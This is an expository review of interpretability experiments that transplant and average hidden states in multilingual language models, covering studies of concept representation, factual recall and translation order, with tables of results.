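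Even with perfect scoring, the three ranges would not show that the model has a language-independent concept of LEMON. In the "limone" range, LEMON comes from the recipient's tokens, not from the transplanted state. The transplant works because the output language appears in the state before the concept does, and it does not separate a language part from a concept part within one state. In the late range, the donor's state may already contain the finished word "libro", in which case the transplant copies an answer and provides little evidence about concepts.

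Dumas and colleagues therefore consider two explanations. In one, the model determines that the answer should be in Chinese, then identifies LEMON in a form that all languages share, and then turns it into a Chinese word. In the other, the model also determines the output language first, but then identifies the French word "citron" and converts it with a mapping specific to French and Chinese. Both explanations predict 柠檬, "limone" and "libro" in the same order.

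The two explanations differ in how many mappings the model has to learn. For $n$ languages, the first, a language-neutral concept, needs $n$ mappings from concepts to words, while the second needs one for each ordered pair of languages, or $n(n-1)$. With ten languages, that is 10 mappings against 90. Needing fewer mappings is not evidence that the model uses a language-neutral concept. Dumas and colleagues tested the two explanations by averaging the states for one concept over several languages.

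## Whether one concept state serves every language

Averaging can test the two explanations because they differ on what the state at the word itself contains. The independence hypothesis is that the state for German "Buch" contains a part for BOOK that is the same in every language, while the entanglement hypothesis is that German BOOK and Spanish BOOK are different states.

If every state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average over $k$ languages is

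$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C^{\ell_i}} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

The concept part comes through unchanged and only the language parts blend. Entangled states offer no such guarantee. Suppose a state consists of three numbers, the last of which is +1 for German and −1 for Spanish. The other two could encode the concept in either of these ways:

| | German BOOK | Spanish BOOK | Average BOOK | German LEMON | Spanish LEMON | Average LEMON |
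|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Entangled | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

In the independent case, averaging removes the language and leaves the concept. In the entangled case, a model can still translate any single state correctly, because the last number shows which code applies. But the averages for BOOK and LEMON are identical, so no mapping could recover the concept from them.

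### Replacing the word to be translated

Dumas and colleagues first checked that patching from a single foreign word works. They replaced the states at "citron", from a chosen layer upwards, with those for German "Buch". When the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, Llama 2 7B gave a high probability to 书 ("book"), which had not appeared as an answer in the last-token experiment. When it began later, the model answered 柠檬 ("lemon").

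The output language stayed Chinese even though the donor prompt asked for Italian. The experimenters could therefore change the concept without changing the language, the reverse of what the "limone" transplant had done.

This result is consistent with both hypotheses. An entangled model could detect that the inserted state is German and apply its German-to-Chinese mapping. However, the result is evidence against a stricter version of entanglement, in which the label "Français" and the five French examples determine which mapping the model applies. Under that version, the model would have applied a French-to-Chinese mapping to a German state and should have failed.

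### Averaging over five languages

To test whether one concept state serves every language, Dumas and colleagues wrote five donor prompts for each concept. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. At each layer, they averaged the five states at the last token of the word and replaced the state at "citron" with the average.

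Across 200 pairs of concepts, the correct Chinese word was more likely with the average than with the single German donor, again when the replacement began in layers 0 to 15. The same improvement appeared in the four other models from the last-token experiment and in Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual.

Averaging can reduce any kind of noise, so the gain might not have come from combining languages. As a control, the researchers averaged five German-to-Italian prompts for the same word, each with different worked examples, and found no gain. They compare averaging over languages to a majority vote, because the model may map a word to a slightly wrong concept state in some languages, and the other languages correct it. With five prompts that all use the same German word, the model would make the same mistake each time, so averaging would not remove it.

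Using Chinese as both an input language of the donors and the output language of the recipient weakens the test. One fifth of the average came from the word that the model was supposed to write, so a model with entangled states might have copied it.

### Describing an averaged concept

A correct first token is a narrow test of whether a state contains a meaning, so Dumas and colleagues also had models write definitions. The recipient prompt listed words with short descriptions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ended with a word still to be described. The researchers replaced the states at that word, in all layers, with the average states for a different concept and let the model continue.

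The researchers used a separate model to turn each generated definition into a vector, then measured how close it was to the average vector of BabelNet's definitions for the concept. For comparison, they also scored a real definition, a definition the tested model wrote when given the word normally, and the word itself repeated in place of a definition. The repeated word is a useful baseline because a text can score well on this measure just by being on the right topic.

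In English, Chinese and French, definitions written from transplanted states scored about as well as normally prompted ones, or better. States averaged over several languages did slightly better than states from one language. Donor states from translation prompts and from definition prompts gave similar results, so the states do not seem to be specific to translation. Results were also similar for Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B. An averaged state therefore contains enough information for the model to describe a thing in a whole phrase, although a similarity score cannot show whether every detail is right.

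### Could entangled states survive averaging?

The argument for independence has this form:

1. If concept and language are independent, the average keeps the concept, and the blend of language parts does no harm.
2. If they are entangled, the average is a mixture that the model cannot use.
3. The model uses the average at least as well as a single state.
4. So concept and language are independent.

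The experiments support the claim that the model can use the average. The doubtful step is the claim that entangled states would not survive averaging. This is true of the entangled code in the table above, where the two languages use the same numbers for different concepts. It is false if each language has directions of its own. Let the states have four numbers, two reserved for each language:

| | BOOK | LEMON |
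|---|---|---|
| German | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Spanish | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Average | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) |

Suppose a model represents concepts separately in German and Spanish, with nothing shared between them. If its German-to-Chinese and Spanish-to-Chinese mappings are both applied to the average of the two states for BOOK, each adds 0.5 to the score of 书, for the same total of 1 that an unmixed state would give. Such a model would also show a majority vote, since several correct mappings could outweigh a mistaken one. Each state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, which leaves room for many directions that hardly interfere with each other. Successful averaging therefore rules out representations that interfere strongly, but not separate ones for each language.

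Subtracting a language's average state from the state of each of its words can also distinguish these cases. If the additive formula holds, translations should then be close together. In the independent code above, German BOOK and Spanish BOOK both become (0.5, −0.5, 0). With separate dictionaries, they become (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5), which share no nonzero coordinates. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction to isolate the language-neutral part of states in NLLB-200, a translation model.

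*Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) reports a similar analysis for emotion words. The study grouped words by the similarity of their states in the middle third of each model's layers. Before the language-dependent part of the states was removed, 13 to 27 per cent of translation pairs fell into the same group, compared with 5 to 10 per cent expected by chance. After it was removed, 61 to 81 per cent did, compared with 16 to 21 per cent expected by chance. The additive formula predicts this result, while the hypothesis of completely separate dictionaries does not. However, this is evidence about how the states are arranged, not about how the model uses them, and 19 to 39 per cent of the pairs still fell into different groups.

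A more realistic formula has a third term for whatever is specific to one concept in one language:

$$z_{C^{\ell}} = z_C + z_{\ell} + r_{C,\ell}$$

Averaging shrinks this remainder. If the remainders for five languages are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their average is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45 per cent, as long as each one. A successful average therefore shows that the common part $z_C$ is enough for translation, but the remainder need not be zero. The majority-vote account requires a remainder, because if every language produced the same concept part, there would be nothing for the other languages to correct.

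Some evidence that seems to support entanglement concerns only the language part $z_{\ell}$. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, compared 400,000 parallel sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French in the small model Llama 3.2 1B. At the beginning, middle and end of the model, 98 to 99 per cent of sentences were closest to the average state of their own language. They conclude that the model has no strictly language-neutral layers. That conclusion is reasonable, but the additive formula also predicts that every state contains its language. In the independent code above, the concept is separate even though the last number identifies the language perfectly.

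There is some causal evidence of such a separation for the output language. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) identifies the 92 directions, out of 4,096, that best account for which output language the prompt's examples call for. Swapping only those directions between two prompts with different output languages scored 65 to 67 per cent, while swapping all the remaining directions scored zero. Because the directions were learned, the concern about dormant pathways applies. The result also comes from layer 30 and describes the choice of output language, not the state of a word the model has just read.

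### What the gains in accuracy consist of

Körner and colleagues ran a larger version of the averaging experiment in January 2026. They used 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B and 398 nouns with human translations, including abstract and rare ones. For a French-to-English recipient prompt, they averaged states from 42 donor prompts, one for each ordered pair of seven other languages. They replaced the states at the recipient's word with these averages from layer 10 onwards and scored the whole word the model wrote.

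The donors never included English or either of the recipient's languages, so the answer could not simply be copied from them, as it could from Chinese in the earlier test. Copying may still have been possible when the output language was Chinese, because Cantonese remained among the donors and many words are written the same way in both. The results for English and Russian output are therefore cleaner.

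The baseline was the model's ordinary translation of the same concept. For instance, if the average encoded CURTAIN and the recipient prompt was from French to English, the baseline was the normal translation of "rideau". For most language pairs, the average did as well as the ordinary translation or better, from early in training onwards. It seems odd that a blend of Finnish, Polish and other words sometimes led to a better English answer than the French word itself.

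A manual analysis explains part of this:

| Word | Ordinary translation | Answer with the averaged state |
|---|---|---|
| French "avocat" | "avocado" | "attorney" |
| Spanish "mañana" | "morning" | "tomorrow" |
| French "tour" | "tour" | "tower" |

"Avocat" means both AVOCADO and ATTORNEY, and the word list accepted only "attorney", though "avocado" was also a correct translation. Few other languages use one word for both, so an average over other languages contains mainly the sense that their words share, and inserting it only removed the ambiguity. "Tour" is spelled like an English word, and the model tends to copy such words instead of translating them. The inserted average came from words spelled differently, which removed the tendency to copy. The model did not become better at translating in these cases.

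Ambiguous words may also explain part of the gain that Dumas and colleagues found from averaging over languages. Their single donor word was German, and averaging would help whenever that word had more than one sense. The control with five German prompts cannot rule this out, because all five contain the same word.

This makes the increase in accuracy over ordinary translation weak evidence for a better concept state, but it hardly affects the finding that averaged states work. To write "attorney", the model must have found ATTORNEY in a blend of states from languages other than French and English. Its ability to translate this blend at all is stronger evidence that the states share a common part across languages.

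Native speakers categorised the wrong answers for English and Chinese, and for a sample of 111 concepts in Russian. More of the answers were partly right than completely wrong. Typical errors included "dress" for SKIRT, "drink" for LIQUOR and "arrow" for ARCHER. An averaged state can therefore lead the model to a related concept without identifying the exact one. Averaging worked least well for rare words. When the recipient prompt was for translation from French or Spanish to English, the model made more mistakes on the rarest concepts with the averaged state than without it. Körner and colleagues attribute this to states that are poorly aligned across languages.

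### Is the common state an English one?

The average can still represent English words even when none of the donor prompts are in English. If the model converts every word it reads into something like the English word, then German, Russian and Korean prompts all yield a state for "book". Their average would also be a state for "book", and the model would translate it well into Chinese. The averaging test cannot distinguish this English-like state from a language-neutral concept, since both provide a single state for all languages.

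As a control, Körner and colleagues took donor states from prompts that ask the model to copy an English word, such as "curtain" to "curtain". If the common state were simply the English word's state, these donors should work best for every output language. When the output was English, they worked best early in training, though the average over other languages was nearly as good. When the output was Chinese or Russian, the English donors were only as good as the average or worse.

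So in EuroLLM, the state of the English word has no special advantage as a starting point for other languages, even though English made up half of the training text for most of the training. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the English donor was a single prompt, while the average combined dozens, which helped resolve ambiguous words. An average of English synonyms or sentences might have done better than one English word. The control makes it unlikely that the common state is identical to the English one, but it could still be closer to English than to other languages.

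The answer also depends on the training data. OLMo-2 7B was trained on a corpus meant to be English that accidentally included some other languages. In this model, English donors were generally better than the average over other languages, especially early on, but only English output was tested. Apertus 8B, whose training covered more than 1,800 languages, showed a much smaller difference. Experiments that add English-derived vectors while a model writes another language test the role of English more directly.

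### Words without a translation

Languages are most likely to share a concept when it is a simple thing that can be drawn. Averaging states across languages cannot test a word like "Waldeinsamkeit", because other languages have no equivalent word to include in the average.

*Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of words that are hard to translate. Some describe a thing that other cultures do not have or do not find relevant. Others have an apparent translation that is more or less specific than the original. Chinese, for example, has several words for "uncle", depending on the exact relationship. Averaging the representations of one of these words, English "uncle" and Spanish "tío" will mostly preserve what the three have in common. The success of the averaging method therefore does not show that the original representations contained only shared meaning.

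Emotion words provide some indirect evidence. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) examined models trained only on Korean and English. They compared adjectives that have a one-word translation with 19 Korean and 27 English adjectives that do not, such as "lovesick". They measured how similar each word was to its closest match in the other language, using 4,000 variants of the analysis that differed in model, layer and other choices. Words without a one-word translation had less similar matches in 94 per cent of the variants for Korean and 97 per cent for English.

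This does not mean that the model ties the meaning of "lovesick" to English, because a concept with no Korean word would have no close Korean neighbour even in a space shared by both languages. The measurements also involve no intervention and come from the first and last layers, while most of the evidence for shared concepts comes from the middle layers.

Definition generation would be a better test because a definition does not require a one-word equivalent. An experimenter could transplant the state of the German word "Waldeinsamkeit" into an English definition prompt. If the model wrote about solitude in the woods, the German state would contain a meaning that the model can express in English. If it wrote only about forests, some of the meaning would have been lost. Dumas and colleagues applied the method only to picturable words.

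### Transplants between models that share nothing

Some of the similarity between languages' concept representations arises without joint training, so the success of averaging need not mean that a model develops common concepts because it learns all its languages together. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, August 2026) showed this by comparing small monolingual models from the Goldfish family. Each model has 125 million parameters and learned one language from its own texts, with its own vocabulary. In a check of the main training corpora, at most 0.1 per cent of the lines in the non-English corpora were in English.

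Two such models have no reason to use the same coordinates. The English model might encode a concept mainly in its third number and the German model in its fortieth. The researchers therefore fitted a rotation for each layer on translated sentences. If the rows of $X$ are the English model's states and the rows of $Y$ are the German model's states for the same sentences, they chose

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W^{\top}W = I} \lVert XW - Y \rVert^2$$

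The condition $W^{\top}W = I$ limits the map to rotations and reflections, so it can turn one arrangement of states to line up with another but cannot change its lengths or angles. After this mapping at the final layer, a sentence's state was closest to that of its own translation in 88.7 per cent of new cases, averaged over 36 language pairs, including some without English. Without the map, the figure was 0.2 per cent.

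They then used the same rotations for patching. They ran the English model on "The capital of France is" and used its states at "France" to replace those at another country's name in a German prompt, from a chosen layer through the last. A patch counted as successful if it raised the German model's probability for the capital of the English prompt's country, here Paris. The 30 countries gave 870 ordered pairs for each of five output languages.

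| State inserted into the recipient model | Successes |
|---|---|
| From the recipient model itself | 76–98% |
| From the English model, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random, with the same average and spread as English states | about 50% |
| From the English model, not rotated | below 50% |

The rotated states have much of the same effect as states from the same model. However, the score counts any increase as a success, however small, and the recipient's original capital can remain the most likely answer. Zhou and colleagues describe the transplants as flipping the prediction, which this score cannot show. They also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language. With the start fixed at layer 2, the success rate from English to German was 80 per cent instead of 85. Rotated states again did better than random ones in six further tasks, such as naming a book's author, with a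 clear difference in the three larger tests.

Results on unrotated states conflict. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* also transplants states between Goldfish models and reports that they steer predictions in meaningful directions without any fitted map, most strongly in the early and middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with the success rates below 50 per cent found by Zhou and colleagues. Their finding is easier to explain, because training two models separately does not give them common coordinates.

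Two languages can share a structure, so that BOOK is related to LEMON and PAPER in the same way in both, or they can share states, so that the same vector represents BOOK in both. In these results, the monolingual models share only a structure. They resemble the entangled code at the start of this section, in which German and Spanish use the first two numbers in opposite order. Swapping those numbers in one language makes the codes match, but averaging the codes without the swap destroys the concept.

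Transplants and averages worked without any rotation in the multilingual models, so their languages share more than a similar structure. This additional overlap is the part of the result that supports independence. The similar structure seems to come largely from the languages and the world they describe, so finding it in a multilingual model is not evidence that the model merged its languages.

How easily a concept passes from one language to another also depends on the training text. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (November 2026), Wang, Vawda and colleagues trained bilingual models with 1.3 billion parameters on English documents and one-sentence summaries in another language. In one version, each summary stood directly before its document; in another, the summaries were separate documents. They transplanted the state of a Japanese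 word into a Japanese-to-English prompt and counted how often the model wrote the right English word. It did so 59 per cent of the time with the summaries attached and 37 per cent when they were separate. The attached version also did better from English to Japanese, and in both directions for Hindi and Bengali. The test measures how well a model can express a transplanted meaning in another language. However, because the donor word and the word it replaced were in the same language, a mapping specific to Japanese and English would be enough to succeed, so the test cannot by itself distinguish such a mapping from a concept shared by both languages.

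## Recalling facts: the relation appears before the language

In word translation, the output language reaches the last token before the concept does. The order appears to be reversed when models recall facts. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) ran similar transplants on factual sentences such as "France's capital is" and found that the last-token state encodes what kind of fact to supply before it encodes which language to use.

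### The parts of a fact

A fact in these experiments has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an object (Paris). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. Unlike a translation prompt, a factual prompt has no label naming the output language, so the model has to infer it from the language of the sentence.

Fierro and colleagues tested three models. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) are decoder-only models like Llama, in which one stack of layers reads the prompt and writes the answer. mT5 (3.7 billion) has separate stacks for the encoder, which reads the whole prompt, and the decoder, which uses the encoder's output to write the answer. The researchers took facts in English and ten other languages from a multilingual collection and kept only those that the model completed correctly.

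They first tried blocking the last token's attention to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject did the most damage in the later layers. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence, which includes the relation, did damage throughout the model. This test therefore could not show when the relation arrives, so they turned to patching.

The donor prompt was always in English. At one layer at a time, its last-token state replaced the one in the recipient prompt. The two prompts shared either their language, their relation or their subject and differed in the other two, so the next word shows what the donor's state contributed:

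| Shared part | Donor prompt | Recipient prompt | Recipient's answer | Mixed answers | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | German | Berlin, French | Paris |
| Relation | France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | Berlín | Berlin, París | Paris |
| Subject | France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | francés | París, French | Paris |

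### When the relation arrives

When both prompts were in English, transplants in the middle layers often produced "Berlin". The donor's state supplied the relation "capital of", and the model applied it to Germany, the recipient's subject. Transplants in later layers produced "Paris", so by then the donor's state contained the object. The change happened at about the layers where the outputs of attention and of the per-token part, projected onto the vocabulary, began to match the final answer.

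Variengien and Winsor had found the same sequence for questions about a text. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the gap between relation and subject in four other decoder-only models with 28 to 36 layers, using only English prompts. It defined onset as the point where at least two consecutive tested layers exceed a success rate of 40 per cent. The relation's onset came 10 to 16 layers before the subject's. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the gap was 4 to 10 layers, but the relation still came first in every model.

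One of Agarwal's controls tests whether the middle layers represent the relation being asked about rather than a finished answer. For example, it patches the state from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. At each model's best layer, 79 to 86 per cent of these patches produced answers like "French", and at most 11 per cent copied the donor prompt's answer, "Japanese".

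The subject is available early, but at its own token rather than the last one. When Agarwal replaced the state at the subject's token in the early layers, the answer switched to the donor's in 90 to 100 per cent of cases. Replacing the last token's state at the same depth switched the answer in about 2 per cent. The delay therefore comes from moving the subject's information to the end of the prompt. Some prompts asked for past tenses, plurals or opposites, so the pattern is not limited to facts about the world.

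### An English state in a Spanish sentence

The pairs with a shared relation test whether the last-token state encodes the output language before or after the object. Unpatched, the model completes "La capital de Alemania es" with "Berlín". The experimenter then replaces the last-token state with the one from "France's capital is". If the inserted state specifies English but does not contain PARIS, the model should take Germany from the Spanish sentence and answer with the English "Berlin". If it contains PARIS but no language, the model should answer with the Spanish "París".

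In this example, the English and Spanish words differ only by an accent. Fierro and colleagues counted a mixed answer only when the two languages spell the word differently, which excludes words such as "Asia". For Russian, Korean or Arabic, the different script makes the result easier to interpret.

Across the seven languages with the most usable data, "Berlin"-type answers appeared in 16 to 51 per cent of pairs in XGLM and 16 to 76 per cent in EuroLLM, while "París"-type answers appeared in at most 9 per cent. This is good evidence that the output language reaches the last token before the object in these models, at least with English donors. However, many pairs never produced a mixed answer as the top prediction, and the rates were much lower for Spanish (26 and 34 per cent) than for Russian (51 and 64 per cent).

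In XGLM and EuroLLM, transplants in the middle layers barely lowered the probability of the original answer, "Berlín", for most languages and sometimes raised it. The English state for "capital of" could therefore replace the Spanish one without making the model answer in English. This suggests that the two languages share a usable representation of the relation.

### Relation without language

The pairs with a shared subject separate the relation from the language. Suppose the state from "France's capital is" replaces the one in "El idioma oficial de Francia es". The answer "París" means that the state supplied the relation but not English. "French" means that it supplied English but not the relation. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of pairs that produced the "París" type of answer, and the second is the percentage for the "French" type:

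| Recipient's language | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 18 / 4 | 42 / 3 | 1 / 8 |
| Vietnamese | 9 / 7 | 4 / 8 | 1 / 12 |
| Turkish | 36 / 6 | 57 / 5 | 3 / 9 |
| Russian | 65 / 4 | 62 / 9 | 6 / 9 |
| Ukrainian | 17 / 17 | 66 / 2 | 4 / 9 |
| Korean | 41 / 22 | 71 / 5 | 2 / 12 |
| Arabic | 40 / 2 | 53 / 1 | 2 / 8 |

In the decoder-only models, the relation usually appeared without the output language. The exceptions, Ukrainian in XGLM and Vietnamese in EuroLLM, come from small samples, with 6 answers of each type for Ukrainian and 4 against 8 for Vietnamese. From these and the other pairs, Fierro and colleagues propose that the relation comes first, then the output language, then the object.

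### The output language as part of a function

Fierro and colleagues interpret the last-token state as a function vector. In the decoder-only models, the function develops in stages. For a relation $r$, an output language $\ell$ and a subject $s$, one can write

$$f_r \;\rightarrow\; f_{r,\ell} \;\rightarrow\; f_{r,\ell}(s) = o^{\ell}$$

where $o^{\ell}$ is the object in language $\ell$. The state first encodes "give the capital", then "give the capital in English". Later layers apply this function to the subject. With Germany as the subject, the result is "Berlin", even if the word the model reads is "Alemania".

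Todd and colleagues defined a function vector as a sum of averaged head outputs. Fierro and colleagues use the term more loosely for the whole state from a single prompt, because that state makes the model perform the same operation on whatever subject the recipient prompt contains. On this reading, the output language is part of the instruction, as Dumas and colleagues had suggested for translation.

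Two studies of translation support the idea that the operation and the language are separate parts of such an instruction. Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B a sentence without asking for a translation. They added the average outputs of two sets of attention heads, one chosen for output language and the other for preserving meaning, each about 1 per cent of the model's heads. The model translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction, but adding either set alone worked poorly. The average outputs for preserving meaning could also come from a different pair of languages with little loss, except where Wolof was involved.

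In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for translation between English and French, German or Spanish. Each vector also raised the ranking of the correct words in other languages. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding a vector for the English word "pass" raised the probability of Spanish "contraseña" by 21 percentage points and Chinese "密码" by half a point (both mean "password"). As the Chinese example shows, a correct word can become more probable and still be an unlikely answer.

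The way Laiyk and colleagues chose the heads helps explain this result. They compared intact examples with examples whose translations they had shuffled among the English words. Both versions contained answers in the same language, so the comparison favoured heads that match words with their translations over heads that select the output language. The study is therefore better evidence for a general translation operation than for how the model represents the output language.

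### Why mT5 does not separate relation and language

In mT5, an English donor also produced answers of the "Berlin" type, in 20 to 38 per cent of pairs with a shared relation, so the output language also reached the last token before the object in this model. But answers of the "París" type were rare in pairs with a shared subject, so there was no clear stage at which the relation was present without the language. According to Fierro and colleagues, the last-token state contains the relation at layers 15 to 21, and the language arrives at around layers 15 to 19.

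They attribute the difference to the architecture. mT5's encoder finishes processing the prompt before the decoder starts, and every decoder layer can attend to the same encoder output, so there is no advantage to extracting the relation and the language at different depths. In a decoder-only model, the states of the earlier tokens are still changing from layer to layer, so the model can learn to copy each piece of information to the last token at the layer where it is easiest to read.

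This explanation is plausible but untested. Simultaneous arrival also does not show that the relation and the language are entangled, a question Fierro and colleagues leave open. The numbers in the table are small, but in all ten languages mT5 gave more answers with the donor's language and the recipient's relation than the reverse. The language may therefore arrive slightly earlier than the relation in this model.

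### Comparing the two orders

Dumas and colleagues describe the order in factual recall as the opposite of the one they found in translation. The two studies, however, compare the output language with different kinds of content:

| Part of the task | Word translation | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Translate (the same in both prompts) | Give the capital, give the language |
| Output language | Italian or Chinese | English or the recipient's language |
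| Item to apply it to | "citron" | "Alemania" |
| Content of the answer | LEMON | BERLIN |

The relation is an instruction about what to retrieve. In translation, the model retrieves the concept by following the instruction, so the concept corresponds to the object in factual recall. In both tasks, the output language comes before the content of the answer.

The translation experiment could not show when the operation appears, because both prompts asked for a translation, and replacing one "translate" with another did not change the answer. Factual recall can show this because "capital of" and "language of" lead to different words. The results are compatible with a single order, in which the operation appears first, then the output language, and then the answer.

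This removes the contradiction but does not establish that both tasks follow the full sequence. Nobody has shown in these word-translation experiments that "translate" reaches the last token before "into Italian". The two may arrive together, because a model needs the output language to produce a translation but not to recall which city is a capital. Only the translation prompts had worked examples and a language label, and the two experiments used different models, so differences in prompts or training could also matter.

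*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared factual recall with translation in one model, Llama 3.2 3B. In both tasks, the logit lens showed the English answer at the last token around layers 21 to 25. The neurons that then produced the word in the target language overlapped only partly between the two tasks. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 would mean the same pattern.

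Lu and colleagues then took the average difference between translation and recall states and added it at layer 21 during recall. Among the test cases where the model had reached the correct English answer, the share with a correct final answer rose from 40 to 68 per cent. The last-token state evidently still contains information about the task when the English answer is already readable. This fits the function-vector account, but it also means that the final steps of translation and recall are not identical.

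### Does the object come before the language?

Other work on factual recall puts the last two stages in a different order. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, studied Llama 2 7B and the 560-million-parameter multilingual model BLOOM. They compared last-token states for the same fact in different languages, for different facts with the same relation, and for facts with different relations. In Llama 2, the states began to differ by relation at around layer 9 and by object at around layer 12, while states for the same fact stayed similar across languages until layer 28. From this and logit lens results, they concluded that the model processes the relation, then finds the object in a shared space, and then converts it to the output language. Lu and colleagues also describe conversion after recall, with the recall taking place in English.

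The relation comes first in all of these studies. They may differ on the other two stages because their methods measure different things. The logit lens shows when a word in the output language becomes readable, which can be long after the model has determined that language. In the same Llama 2 model, Dumas and colleagues could change the language of a translation from layer 12 onwards, far earlier than layer 28, where Wang and colleagues found the conversion. The model may therefore select the language early, find the object in a form close to English, and convert it to the selected language only at the end.

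Fierro and colleagues test the alternative more directly, using pairs with a shared relation. If the state contained PARIS before it contained a language, a transplant at that depth should have produced "París", but it rarely did. This is evidence against "object first" in XGLM and EuroLLM. It does not settle the question for Llama 2 or BLOOM, where Wang and colleagues made no such transplants.

### English donors and correct answers

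Every donor used English, which limits this conclusion. An English answer might result from a general default to English rather than a specific choice of language. *Language Defaults Before Content* supports this possibility. It reports that in sentence translation, donors with English output switched the recipient's output to English regardless of which sentence they came from, mostly at earlier layers than donors for other languages. A Korean donor in the factual task might transfer the object before it transfers Korean. Without such donors, the results show only when a state can make the model answer in English, and extending them to output languages in general is an assumption.

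Some samples were also very small, because the models often failed outside English. XGLM completed 1,812 of 4,147 English facts correctly but only 213 of 4,144 Ukrainian ones. It completed 116 correctly in Korean, 13 in Hebrew, 7 in Persian and 6 in Japanese. EuroLLM completed 107 correctly in Hebrew, 42 in Japanese and 31 in Persian. Fierro and colleagues excluded these languages from their main analysis of the model concerned, but they kept Hebrew, Japanese and Persian for mT5, which completed at least 358 facts correctly in each.

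A large number of pairs can come from only a few facts. In XGLM, the 532 Persian pairs with a shared relation came from just seven Persian facts, each combined with many English donors. XGLM had 46 pairs with a shared subject in Korean and 35 in Ukrainian, while EuroLLM had 19 in Hebrew and one in Japanese.

Keeping only correct answers makes the transplants easier to interpret, but the resulting order describes only successful recall. In a failure reported by Wang and colleagues, Llama 2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The English answer "Ottawa" was readable in its middle layers, but the model wrote 多伦多 (Toronto). In Lu and colleagues' tests, about a fifth of the wrong answers followed a correct English answer in the middle layers. In the rest, the correct English answer never became the top prediction, so the model had failed at an earlier stage.

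## Translating whole sentences: an early switch to English, then content, then the target language

The factual-recall experiments used only English donors. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer of the University of Oslo vary the donor's output language and have the model translate whole sentences. Their main model is Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer Google model, in the version without instruction training. They conclude that its last-token state first carries a default towards English (layers 15 and 16), then the content (layer 17), and finally, at around layer 24, the target language, if it isn't English. If so, content comes before language for Ukrainian or Chinese, the reverse of what Dumas and colleagues found with donors whose output language was Italian.

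### One sentence, two translation directions

The experiment uses sentences that exist in many languages. Each prompt contains five example translations, the sentence to translate, and finally the name of the output language followed by a colon. The transplant replaces the state at this colon.

For every sentence, Qian and Scherrer pair a translation direction that the model handles badly (the recipient) with one that it handles well (the donor). For example, Gemma translates many sentences poorly from Kashmiri into Chinese but well from Hindi into English. To qualify for this pairing, a sentence had to score below 0.40 in the first direction and at least 0.90 in the second on xCOMET-XL, a neural network that rates translations from 0 to 1, and 500 sentences did. The cut-offs vary between pairings but are always at least 0.10 apart.

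The 22 pairings fall into three groups:

| What the two directions share | Example (recipient / donor) | Pairings | What a transplant can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output language | Kashmiri to English / Hindi to English | 7 | Content |
| Input language | English to Ukrainian / English to Russian | 9 | Output language |
| Neither | Kashmiri to Chinese / Hindi to English | 6 | Both, if other donors separate them |

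The researchers change one layer at a time, and only while the model produces the first token of the translation. The model then writes the rest without intervention, although the altered states can still affect later tokens through attention. A translation that begins in English is also more likely to continue in English, so the experiment mainly measures how a translation starts.

### Four kinds of donor

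If a transplant improves the recipient's translation, the donor may have supplied the meaning of the sentence, or only the information that the answer should be in English. To separate these, Qian and Scherrer compare four donors:

| Donor | What the recipient run receives | What an effect would show |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The state from the donor run on the same sentence | Something in the state matters, whether content or language |
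| Shuffled | The state from the donor run on another sentence | The effect does not need this sentence's content |
| Mean | The average state over all donor runs, rescaled to normal length | The effect does not need any single sentence's content |
| Mean difference | Its own state plus the average donor state minus the average recipient state | One direction is enough, and the rest of the state can stay |

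The content of the donor sentence is irrelevant to the effect if all four donors produce it equally, and necessary if only the matched donor does.

### English at layers 15 and 16

Six pairings combine a donor that asks for English with a recipient that asks for another language. Over their 980 sentences, transplants before layer 15 had almost no effect. Then all four donors pushed the output towards English together. The table shows the gain in chrF++, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many character sequences and words the output shares with a reference, here the English translation:

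| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
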